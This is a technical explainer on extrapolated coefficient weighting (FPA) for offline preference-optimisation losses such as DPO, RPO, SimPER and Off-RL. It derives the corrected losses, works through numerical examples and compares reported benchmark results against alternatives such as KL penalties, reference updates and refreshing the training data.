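Computing the gradient at the current policy also has drawbacks. Scores change direction during training. If the scores of a correct and an incorrect solution are about to become more aligned, a gradient computed at the predicted point would reflect that, but FPA's gradient reflects only their current angle. The theoretical guarantees of optimistic mirror descent also don't carry over automatically, because they assume that the real step uses the complete gradient from the provisional point. Those guarantees improve as the guessed gradient gets closer to the one that follows.

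A full look-ahead would also need much more computation and memory. The combined logits come from two networks, and no single set of parameters produces them, so there is no network at the predicted point to differentiate. Extrapolating the weights, as Wang and colleagues did, would provide one, but it would need its own forward and backward pass at every update, plus memory for another copy of the model.

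## Putting the estimate into DPO, RPO, SimPER and offline policy gradients

FPA can correct any loss whose update has the form $C_w\,s(y_w) - C_l\,s(y_l)$, because it uses its estimate only to set the coefficients. It computes them from $\hat\pi_\theta$ instead of $\pi_\theta$ and leaves the scores unchanged.

### One training step

1. Take a batch of stored prompts and responses.
2. Run the current policy over each prompt and response, keeping what backpropagation needs. Run the frozen reference policy over the same text without gradients. Each run gives a full set of logits at every position.
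3. At every position of the response, compute $(1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$ at 32-bit precision.
4. Apply the softmax over the whole vocabulary and read off the log-probability of the token that the stored response has there. The sum over the response, without the prompt or padding, is the predicted log-probability $\log\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.
5. Put the predicted log-probabilities into the method's formula for its coefficients.
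6. Stop the gradient through the coefficients.
7. Multiply each coefficient by the current policy's log-probability of the same response, with a plus sign for a chosen response and a minus sign for a rejected one. The negative of the batch average is the loss.

Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, should be off. Otherwise the two sets of logits differ before the first update, and the extrapolation multiplies this random difference.

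DPO already runs a reference policy, but SimPER and Off-RL do not, so adding FPA to them reintroduces a second model.

### The four corrected losses

Two predicted quantities appear in the formulas. The predicted length-normalised probability is $\hat p(y) = \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and the predicted margin is

$$\hat m = \log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

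For DPO, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{sg}\big[\beta\sigma(-\beta\hat m)\big]\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Reasoning Preference Optimization (RPO), which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term to DPO that raises the length-normalised log-probability of the chosen response. A constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this term, and the first version of FPA used $\alpha = 1$. The corrected loss is

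$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{sg}\big[\beta\sigma(-\beta\hat m)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \text{sg}\big[\beta\sigma(-\beta\hat m)\big]\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

In the appendix of the paper's first version, this formula appears to have a misplaced bracket and has a minus sign before $\alpha/|y_w|$. The paper's table of coefficients and the derivative of the RPO loss both have a plus sign there.

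For SimPER, each response has its own predicted weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sg}[\hat p(y_w)]}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\text{sg}[\hat p(y_l)]}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

For Off-RL, the average is over single responses, and $R$ is again the reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{\text{sg}[\hat p(y)]}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

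With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the current policy, so each of these losses must have the same gradient as the original method. Comparing the two gradients on one batch is therefore a good test of an implementation, and they should agree up to rounding error. At the first step they should agree for every $\lambda$, because the two sets of logits are still equal.

The corrected loss will not match the original loss in value. At a margin of zero, DPO's ordinary loss is 0.69, while the corrected loss is −0.5 if the chosen response has a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −40. The corrected loss can also rise while training is going well, so the original loss is worth logging for monitoring.

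### One pair in all four losses

Suppose both responses in a pair have 100 tokens, and the reference policy gives every token a probability of 0.80. Training has lowered this to 0.76 in the chosen response and 0.70 in the rejected one, while the alternatives at each position have grown in proportion. The margin is 8.2, and both responses have become less likely, as they often do in mathematics. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the coefficients, multiplied by 1,000, are:

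| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, both responses | 30.5 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| RPO, chosen | 40.5 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| RPO, rejected | 30.5 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| SimPER or Off-RL, chosen | 7.60 | 7.15 | 6.65 |
| SimPER or Off-RL, rejected | 7.00 | 5.76 | 4.43 |

Extrapolation cuts DPO's coefficient to a third at $\lambda = 1$ and to an eighteenth at $\lambda = 2$, but the same values reduce SimPER's rejected coefficient by only 18 and 37 per cent. This is because DPO's margin sums the movement of all the tokens, while SimPER averages it. A $\lambda$ tuned for one loss is therefore a poor choice for setting $\lambda$ in another.

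The ratio of the rejected coefficient to the chosen one determines whether entanglement lowers the chosen response's probability. This ratio stays at 1 in DPO, but drops from 0.75 to 0.51 and then 0.14 in RPO, and from 0.92 to 0.81 and then 0.67 in SimPER.

### DPO: a larger β inside the sigmoid

The rule for how far the estimate moves a token's log-probability, summed over each response, gives the predicted margin:

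$$\hat m = (1+\lambda)\,m - \lambda\,\big[D(y_w) - D(y_l)\big]$$

Here $D(y)$, which comes from the normaliser of the estimate, is the sum of the Rényi divergences between the current and reference policies at all positions of the response. If we ignore $D(y)$ for now, extrapolation multiplies the margin inside the sigmoid by $1+\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this lowers the sigmoid factor from 0.27 to 0.18 for a margin of 10 and raises it from 0.73 to 0.82 for a margin of −10.

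So the correction shifts influence from pairs that the policy has already separated to pairs where it has moved in the wrong direction. Without extrapolation, the pair at −10 counts 2.7 times as much as the pair at +10. This ratio rises to 4.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 20 at $\lambda = 2$.

A larger $\beta$ would do much the same. Write $\beta' = (1+\lambda)\beta$. Then

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(1+\lambda)m\big) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\beta'\,\sigma(-\beta' m)$$

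The right-hand side is the coefficient of ordinary DPO at $\beta'$, divided by a constant. Corrected DPO is therefore ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$ and proportionally smaller gradients. Adam almost entirely cancels this constant factor. Apart from the normaliser, a corrected run with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ should therefore follow nearly the same path as an ordinary DPO run with $\beta = 0.2$, which doesn't need a full set of reference logits.

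The revised version of the FPA paper reports plain DPO runs on Qwen3-4B-Base at three values of $\beta$. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 47.9 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5 at 0.2 and 44.8 at 0.3. Three runs at 0.1 with different seeds averaged 47.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the drops at 0.2 and 0.3 are probably real. If the normaliser made no difference, extrapolation at $\lambda = 1$ or 2 would therefore make DPO worse on this model. The revised version has no run that tests this, because it applies the estimate only to Off-RL. Any test of corrected DPO should include plain DPO at $\beta'$ as a baseline, since a gain over DPO at the original $\beta$ might only mean that $\beta$ was too small.

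The equivalence also shows where the policy ends up when judges disagree. Suppose they prefer one response 73 times in 100. The upward and downward gradients then cancel on average when $\sigma(\beta\hat m)$ equals 0.73, which for $\beta = 0.1$ is a predicted margin of 10. Ordinary DPO stops at an actual margin of 10, while the corrected loss at $\lambda = 1$ stops at about 5, because the predicted margin is already 10 by then. Whether that is too early depends on whether 10 was the right target, but the final policy is certainly closer to the reference than under ordinary DPO.

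The normaliser makes the correction different from a larger $\beta$. Divergence tends to be larger where the policy has moved further, so if the policy has moved more on the rejected response than on the chosen one, $D(y_l)$ exceeds $D(y_w)$ and the predicted margin grows further. In the 100-token pair, multiplying the margin by two gives 16.4, and the normaliser adds 5.1. At $\lambda = 2$ it adds 16 to a margin of 25. These amounts are large because the policy has moved on every token in the example. For small movements the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so early in a run the correction is nearly equivalent to changing $\beta$.

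The normaliser is a sum over positions. Divergences in a shared opening cancel because both responses have the same contexts there, but the effect of a length difference remains. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer and the average divergence is 0.05 per position, the extra tokens alone raise the predicted margin by 5 at $\lambda = 1$. Corrected DPO then gives less weight to pairs with long rejected responses, whether or not the model has learned those pairs.

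In the first version, Oh and colleagues describe the extrapolated coefficient as an early brake for DPO. This description fits pairs whose margin has grown, but when the margin is negative, the correction increases the coefficient. The correction has no effect when the probabilities of both responses have fallen by the same amount, which is the case where current-policy weights were most useful. For example, if the token probabilities in both responses have fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, the actual and predicted margins are both zero, and the coefficient stays at its starting value for every $\lambda$.

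Equal coefficients also leave the direction of each pair's update unchanged. If the two scores are so aligned that DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response, corrected DPO lowers it too, by a smaller step. The mix of pairs in a batch can still shift towards pairs that do less damage, but the formula does not select for them.

### RPO: the constant term takes over

RPO's extra term doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities, so extrapolation doesn't change it. As the predicted margin grows, the DPO part shrinks and the constant push on the chosen response makes up more of the chosen coefficient. In the table, its share rises from about a quarter at $\lambda = 0$ to 86 per cent at $\lambda = 2$. For pairs that the policy has already separated, corrected RPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions.

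This changes the update direction within a pair, which the correction can't do in DPO. With the two gradients from the earlier example, the chosen response becomes more likely once the ratio of coefficients is below 0.74. For 300-token responses and without the normaliser, plain RPO reaches that threshold at a margin of 22.6, while the corrected version reaches it at 11.3 with $\lambda = 1$ and at 7.5 with $\lambda = 2$. A chosen response that entanglement is pulling down would therefore start to recover much sooner.

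Corrected RPO can again be compared with a simpler run, plain RPO with both $\beta$ and $\alpha$ multiplied by $1+\lambda$. Apart from the normaliser, the corrected update equals that run's update divided by $1+\lambda$. In the revised version's sweep on Qwen3-4B-Base, raising $\alpha$ alone to 2 lowered accuracy from 45.3 to 42.8 per cent, but the sweep included no run with both raised.

### SimPER and Off-RL: the rejected weight can fall alone

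In SimPER and Off-RL, the weight of a rejected response can drop while the weight of the chosen one barely moves. Without the normaliser, a mean token probability that has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70 gives a weight of $0.70^3/0.80^2 = 0.54$ at $\lambda = 2$. The normaliser is never below 1, so the weight is at most 0.54. In the worked pair the weight is 0.44, whereas Off-RL itself would still use 0.70.

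Suppose instead that the chosen response has risen slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82 per token. The ratio of coefficients is then 0.85 in plain SimPER, 0.69 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.52 at $\lambda = 2$. In the earlier two-gradient example, the chosen response rose and the rejected one fell when this ratio was between 0.60 and 0.74. Plain SimPER is above that range, $\lambda = 1$ is inside it, and $\lambda = 2$ is below it, where both responses rise. This overshoot partly corrects itself, because a rejected response that starts to recover also gets a higher estimate. Still, a large $\lambda$ can overcorrect so much that training no longer teaches the model to avoid the mistake.

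In the revised version, Oh and colleagues recorded the weights during training and divided the average weight of incorrect solutions in the FPA run by the average in a plain Off-RL run. The two averages were similar at first, then FPA's became much smaller, and late in training the ratio moved back towards 1. By then Off-RL's own weights had fallen, because its incorrect solutions had lost most of their probability. The ratio's late rise therefore has little to do with FPA's correction weakening.

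They also counted how often a weight for an incorrect solution fell below 0.2. In a long FPA run, the count rose early, before accuracy visibly fell. This is expected from the formula. If a solution starts at 0.80 per token and its alternatives grow in proportion, its weight at $\lambda = 2$ reaches 0.2 when the current probability is still about 0.61, whereas in Off-RL the probability itself has to fall to 0.2. The timing is therefore good evidence that FPA reduces weights early, but not, on its own, that it reduces them for the right solutions.

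On the chosen side, predicted weights can worsen a drawback of SimPER's weights, because a correct solution that is losing probability gets an even smaller weight. The effect was severe in an ablation in the revised version, where average accuracy fell to 18.6 per cent, from 38.8 before training, with predicted weights on correct solutions only and current-policy weights on incorrect ones. Using predicted weights on incorrect solutions only gave 47.9 per cent, compared with 46.3 for plain Off-RL and 51.8 for predicted weights on both.

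Applying the estimate to correct solutions is ruinous on its own, but it adds four points when the estimate is also applied to incorrect ones. Once the weights on incorrect solutions are small enough, correct solutions stop losing probability, and the estimate then raises their weights instead of lowering them. The predicted weights of correct solutions are therefore the first thing to check in an FPA run. If they keep falling after the opening phase, the correction is making correct solutions lose more probability.

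Off-RL trains on single responses, so the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions also affect their total weights. If only one of eight sampled solutions is correct, the seven incorrect ones together outweigh it by 6.4 to 1, using the current probabilities from the table. Extrapolation lowers this ratio to 5.6 at $\lambda = 1$ and 4.7 at $\lambda = 2$. Predicted weights correct for the expected change in each solution's probability, but only slightly for the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions.

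### Pairs that DPO already weakens too early

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO stops pushing too soon on many pairs. This conflicts with the case for an earlier brake, which rests on DPO pushing for too long.

Their argument depends on the difference between DPO's margin and the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. The margin is the gap under the current policy minus the gap under the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, with a gap of −3, and training has narrowed this to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the current policy. But the margin is +2, and with $\beta = 1$ DPO's sigmoid factor has already dropped from 0.50 to 0.12. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction,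 and pairs with a negative gap under the reference "pessimistic".

Extrapolation makes it worse. At $\lambda = 1$ the predicted margin is about 4 and the factor is 0.018, so a pair that the policy still gets wrong has almost no influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, extrapolation would lower this pair's factor only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.40, but log-probability gaps on long responses are much bigger. A gap that has gone from −30 to −10 gives the same factors at $\beta = 0.1$ as the original example does at $\beta = 1$.

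About 45 per cent of the UltraFeedback training pairs were pessimistic even under a reference already trained on preferences with SimPO, and weaker references had more such pairs. Length may explain part of this, since the gap compares whole responses and a longer chosen response tends to have a lower probability.

The proposed remedy, Hybrid-DPO (abbreviated HyPO, as is an unrelated method by Song and colleagues), replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative. In the example, this raises the sigmoid factor from 0.12 to 0.73. With the same starting model and training settings, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9 per cent of evaluation pairs after DPO and 60.4 per cent after Hybrid-DPO. In 55.9 per cent of comparisons, an automated judge preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers to DPO's.

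The main result, an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over DPO, also reflects a better reference policy and a constant of 10 subtracted from every margin to keep the coefficients high for longer. In the ablation on two Llama models, the full method led DPO by 8.9 points on average, and clipping alone accounted for 4.7 points. Subtracting the constant has nearly the opposite effect to FPA, which reduces the coefficients sooner.

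Hybrid-DPO and FPA can both be right, because they address different failures. Hybrid-DPO's experiments train on general instructions, with chosen and rejected responses from other models, and pushing harder there seems to do little harm. FPA is for long solutions that share most of their steps, where entanglement makes pushing harder risky.

A negative gap also may not mean that the policy is still wrong. A model isn't used to choose between two stored responses, and it will almost certainly generate neither when they are several hundred tokens long. A policy can solve a problem every time and still give one short incorrect solution a higher probability than one long correct solution. The better win rates are stronger evidence for Hybrid-DPO than the gaps are. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid-DPO also depends on reliable labels, because when a label is wrong and the reference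 model ranks the pair correctly, the method pushes the policy harder towards the worse response.

The objection is weaker against SimPER and Off-RL, because their weights depend on a response's absolute probability as well as on how that probability has changed. Suppose a rejected response has gone from 0.95 to 0.90 per token, while the chosen one has stayed at 0.60. Off-RL gives the rejected response a weight of 0.90, which FPA lowers to 0.67 at $\lambda = 2$. This reduction is early for a response that is still so likely, but the weight remains above the chosen response's 0.60, whereas DPO's factor could have dropped close to zero.

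In DPO, the two ideas could be combined by extrapolating the policy's gap and clipping only the reference's, though neither paper tests this. In the example, a gap that went from −3 to −1 would be extrapolated to +1 at $\lambda = 1$, ignoring the normaliser. The sigmoid factor would be 0.27, compared with 0.73 for Hybrid-DPO and 0.018 for extrapolated DPO. The pair's weight would fall because the policy was predicted to rank it correctly, not because the policy had improved on a poor reference.

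### Extrapolated weights in WPO

The estimate seems to fit naturally into WPO, which already multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight behind a stop-gradient. That weight would instead be computed as $\hat p(y_w)\,\hat p(y_l)$. Neither version of the FPA paper tests this or compares FPA with WPO. Zhou et al. and Vu et al. used only current-policy weights.

If the tokens of both responses fall from 0.80 to 0.70, the formulas give a WPO weight without alignment of 0.49. With extrapolation, the weight is 0.33 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.20 at $\lambda = 2$. Extrapolation has no effect on DPO in this case, so the estimate would be more useful here in WPO's weight than in DPO's sigmoid. Both responses would still share one weight, so the direction of each pair's update would not change. Zhou and colleagues found that weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well, which suggests trying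 $\hat p(y_l)$ first. This would also avoid the feedback through correct solutions that caused the collapse in Off-RL.

Extrapolation would also bring back the denominator that WPO's weight lacks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises WPO for this omission, though WPO still consistently beat DPO in that paper's experiments. Apart from its normaliser, the extrapolated probability is

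$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

If the reference policy generated the responses, the bracket is exactly the importance ratio. Some of the benefit of extrapolated weights might therefore come from correcting for the data source rather than from forecasting. This correction would explain little in the worked pair. The reference gave both responses the same probability, so weighting by the length-normalised ratio alone leaves the rejected coefficient at 0.92 of the chosen one, as in plain SimPER. On real data the reference probabilities differ, so a run weighted by the ratio alone would help separate the effect of the correction from that of forecasting, for both Off-RL and WPO.

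## Choosing between reweighting, simpler remedies and fresh data

Extrapolated weights require keeping a reference policy in memory and tuning $\lambda$, so they are worth using only if they outperform simpler remedies. Most alternatives change how strongly the stored responses influence the policy's updates. Sampling new responses usually takes the most resources, but it is the only remedy that removes the lag between the data and the current policy.

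### A lower learning rate

Lowering the learning rate addresses neither lag. The coefficients at any given probabilities stay the same, so a slower run with the same number of updates is close to a normal run stopped early. This can still help if the run ends before the damage occurs.

In the first version of the FPA paper, Oh and colleagues tested whether their correction merely slows training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with learning-rate schedules that imitated the decline in FPA's coefficients, lowering the final rate to 90 per cent for DPO and RPO and to 80 per cent for SimPER. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

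| | MATH500, plain | MATH500, slower | MATH500, FPA | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, slower | GSM8K, FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.68 | 66.80 | 66.47 | 80.15 | 80.71 | 81.96 |
| RPO | 65.08 | 66.45 | 68.05 | 80.24 | 80.81 | 83.80 |
| SimPER | 67.05 | 66.92 | 72.80 | 79.97 | 79.82 | 82.06 |

The paper's conclusion that the slower schedules bring no benefit holds for SimPER. On MATH500, however, slower DPO did at least as well as corrected DPO, and slower RPO gained 1.4 points over plain RPO. The standard errors are about half a point, so the two DPO remedies are tied there. These errors cover only the randomness of sampling answers from one trained model, so the real uncertainty is larger. The pattern is consistent with the formulas, since in DPO the correction can't change the direction of a pair's update and so can do little more than shrink the step, while in SimPER it can lower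 the rejected coefficient alone.

The revised version tests a wider range of learning rates on Qwen3-4B-Base, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks. Doubling the usual rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ lowered DPO's accuracy from 47.85 to 34.63 per cent and Off-RL's from 46.26 to 36.78, leaving both below the starting model's 38.75. At $1 \times 10^{-6}$, DPO reached only 39.18 and Off-RL 43.80. The runs made at most three passes over the data, so those at the lower rate may have ended too soon. The sharp drop at the higher rate matters more in practice, because the effect of too high a learning rate can be mistaken for a drift problem.

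### Weaker penalties and a KL penalty

Shrinking the reward for incorrect solutions, the obvious fix if they affect training too strongly, lowered Off-RL's average score. In the revised version of their paper, Oh and colleagues multiplied the gradients of these solutions by 0.5 or 0.3. The better setting, 0.5, averaged 45.09 per cent, compared with 51.77 per cent for Off-RL with FPA.

The two-gradient example suggests a reason. In that example, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely when the ratio of their coefficients was between 0.60 and 0.74. Off-RL's ratio in the earlier 100-token pair was 0.92, so halving the penalty gives 0.46, where both responses become more likely. A factor of 0.75 would give 0.69, which is within the range, but the sweep has no value between 0.5 and 1. A fixed factor also weakens the penalty from the first update and on every incorrect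 solution, including those the policy still produces often. The result is evidence against strong fixed scaling, but weaker evidence about mild scaling.

A KL penalty did better. It subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{KL}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{Off-RL}} - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

This direction of the divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, which are already in the dataset. The opposite direction, usual in online training, would need samples from the current policy. At a single position, the penalty adds $\tau\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}(u) - \pi_\theta(u))$ to the push on the logit of token $u$. This term is zero at the start and grows as the policy moves away, so a rejected token whose probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10 is pushed back up by $0.6\,\tau$. The term depends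 on current probabilities, so the coefficient lag remains, and it treats correct and incorrect solutions alike.

Average accuracy was 46.28 per cent at $\tau = 0.004$, 46.34 at 0.04 and 48.41 at 0.4. The largest value tried was the best, so a stronger penalty might do better. The next table separates GSM8K from the other six benchmarks because the averages hide a large difference there. All figures come from single runs on Qwen3-4B-Base.

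| Method | All seven | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.75 | 75.52 | 32.63 |
| DPO | 47.85 | 85.05 | 41.65 |
| RPO, $\alpha = 1$ | 45.30 | 88.61 | 38.08 |
| DPOP, strength 50 | 44.94 | 82.30 | 38.71 |
| Off-RL | 46.26 | 86.80 | 39.50 |
| Off-RL, learning rate $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 43.80 | 80.30 | 37.71 |
| Off-RL, penalty halved | 45.09 | 86.90 | 38.12 |
| Off-RL, KL penalty | 48.41 | 76.61 | 43.71 |
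| Off-RL with FPA | 51.77 | 91.60 | 45.13 |

Almost two thirds of FPA's lead over the KL penalty comes from GSM8K, where the penalised run barely improved on the starting model. On the other six benchmarks, the KL penalty's average is 1.4 points below FPA's but above the 43.21 of the weakest of FPA's three seeds. FPA's result also depends on tuning. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the values on either side of the chosen $\lambda = 2$, FPA averaged 48.72 and 47.40 across all seven benchmarks, close to the KL penalty's 48.41. The KL penalty is therefore competitive with FPA on hard problems, but has an unexplained weakness on easy ones.

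DPO has a built-in KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 changed little in the same sweep, giving an average of 47.30. Much smaller values can work for general instruction following. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7B models on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2. The Mistral model's score rose from 14.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model peaked at 10.5 with $\beta = 0.02$ and degenerated at 0.005.

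Their measurements also show that the validation pairs can be misleading. As $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of pairs in which the Tulu policy gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one kept rising, from 46 to 68 per cent, yet the policy's own answers broke down at 0.005.

### Extra terms for the chosen response

RPO and DPOP leave the penalty on the rejected response in place and push the chosen one up. RPO adds a constant to the chosen coefficient throughout training. DPOP, from *Smaug*, adds a term that acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference policy:

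$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta m - \lambda_{\text{DPOP}}\,\max(0, -a_w)\big)\big]$$

Here $a_w$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response. While it is zero or higher, this is plain DPO. Below zero, differentiating gives a ratio of rejected to chosen coefficient of

$$\frac{C_l}{C_w} = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \lambda_{\text{DPOP}}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the strength of 50 used in the revised FPA paper, the ratio is 0.002. When the probability of a chosen response falls below its starting value, DPOP training on that pair therefore becomes almost pure imitation of the response, and it returns to DPO once the probability recovers.

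The sweep covered strengths of 5, 50 and 500, which averaged 44.58, 44.94 and 44.79 per cent. The averages are nearly the same because all three strengths give ratios close to zero. A strength near 0.05 would give a ratio of 0.67, which is inside the range from the two-gradient example. The sweep therefore missed the values where the strength would matter most.

RPO and DPOP both finished behind plain DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, where RPO beat DPO on GSM8K but trailed it on the other six benchmarks. In the first version, averaged over three models and two benchmarks, RPO scored 61.29 per cent, DPO 61.08 and DPOP 59.96. Neither method's added term corrects for the data lag or extrapolates to a later policy. The terms keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found for DPOP on summaries, but this didn't make the policies more accurate in these mathematics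 runs. The chosen solution is only one of many correct ones, and imitating it doesn't make the mistakes less likely.

### Updating the reference policy

DPO measures its margin against a frozen reference model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) instead update the reference from the policy during training. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update averages the two models' parameters at every step, with weight $\alpha$ on the policy and $1-\alpha$ on the old reference.

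Part of the DPO loss's curvature is proportional to $\sigma(\beta m)\,(1 - \sigma(\beta m))$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and under 0.01 when $\beta m$ reaches 5. The researchers suspect that a policy that has started lowering the probability of its chosen responses gets stuck because the loss has become too flat to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

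A hard reference update also resets every coefficient to $\beta/2$, so training keeps pushing the policy instead of slowing early. Suppose judges prefer one response 73 times in 100, so that DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ stops at a margin of 10. After a hard update, training can add another 10 from the new starting point. Three updates allow a total of 40, the same as a single run with $\beta = 0.025$. Soft updates reduce the slowdown even more. With $\alpha = 0.5$ at every step and a steadily moving policy, the reference trails by about one update, so the margins stay near zero and all pairs keep roughly the same coefficient for the whole run.

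Updating the reference model still gave good results. On a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while hard and soft updates both lowered the probability of those sequences. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, hard updates every 512 steps significantly improved on DPO in both dialogue and summarisation, and soft updates worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6. With Llama 3 on general benchmarks, Gorbatovski and colleagues report gains of 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO. The versions with an updated reference also produced better answers at the same KL divergence from the original model, which a lower $\beta$ alone wouldn't obviously explain.

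All of this evidence comes from chat and summarisation, where small values of $\beta$ also helped. On long mathematical solutions, a reset would bring back the full penalty on incorrect solutions that the policy has already abandoned. A reset is therefore a remedy for runs that have stopped learning too early, but it is risky for runs with strong entanglement. It would also affect FPA, which would have no movement to extrapolate after each hard update, so its estimate would start again from the current policy.

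### Perturbing the output layer

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss unchanged but changes where the optimiser computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the parameters a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original parameters. The standard version nearly doubles the computation per update. The paper's version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, the last matrix before the logits, and adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time.

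Logits-SAM computes its gradient after a small step that raises the DPO loss, which makes the rejected response slightly more likely and the chosen one slightly less likely. If the score is again $1-p$, where $p$ is the response's probability, this gradient pushes the rejected response down a little less and the chosen one up a little more. Logits-SAM therefore changes mainly the scores, using a point slightly behind the current policy, whereas FPA uses a forecast to change the coefficients. Without a forecast, logits-SAM addresses neither lag, but it acts on the fall in chosen probabilities. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, it raised the log-probability of chosen responses and slowed the fall of rejected ones.

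On TL;DR summaries, DPO's win rate over the starting model rose from 84.2 to 89.6 per cent, with GPT-5-mini as judge. On HH dialogue it rose from 70.5 to 72.3 per cent. These figures use the best of three values of $\rho$. Luo and colleagues report four comparisons on these datasets. Only $\rho = 10^{-4}$ improved all four, and $\rho = 10^{-2}$ made all four worse.

In a safety test, DPO lowered the rate at which Gemma-2B-IT refused harmful requests from 72.3 to 70.8 per cent on the test set, while logits-SAM raised it to 75.4. An earlier method called CHES, which discards the half of the pairs most likely to lower the probabilities of chosen responses, gave 78.5, and combining it with logits-SAM gave 87.7. Removing such pairs is another simple remedy to try before changing the loss. None of these tests used long mathematical solutions, where this may leave few pairs to train on.

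### How often the data need refreshing

The methods discussed so far all train on the same stored responses. The clearest evidence of how much this hurts performance is in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the current policy to the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO copies it once, before training, online DPO copies it after every update, and semi-online settings fall in between.

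The mathematics runs used problems with checkable answers. The instruction runs used user prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, along with the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the Arena-Hard score. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Generator refreshed | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
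|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, and it nearly doubled offline DPO's gain on MATH500. The offline responses came from the same starting model, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of their age. However, some configurations also updated the reference policy along with the generator, and the previous remedy suggests that this can help by itself. Even so, the result shows that data lag can lower the score by several points, and that removing most of the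 lag doesn't require fully online training.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a much longer interval between rounds of generation. It makes 4,096 updates with only four rounds, so each batch of responses is used for 1,024 updates. Each round runs as a separate job, so the generator doesn't have to stay in memory during training. The method, $\mu$-GRPO, replaces GRPO's default clipping range and adds a veto on some updates from below-average responses. Both changes restrain updates on old data, so a long interval seems to make the kind of correction used in offline training necessary again.

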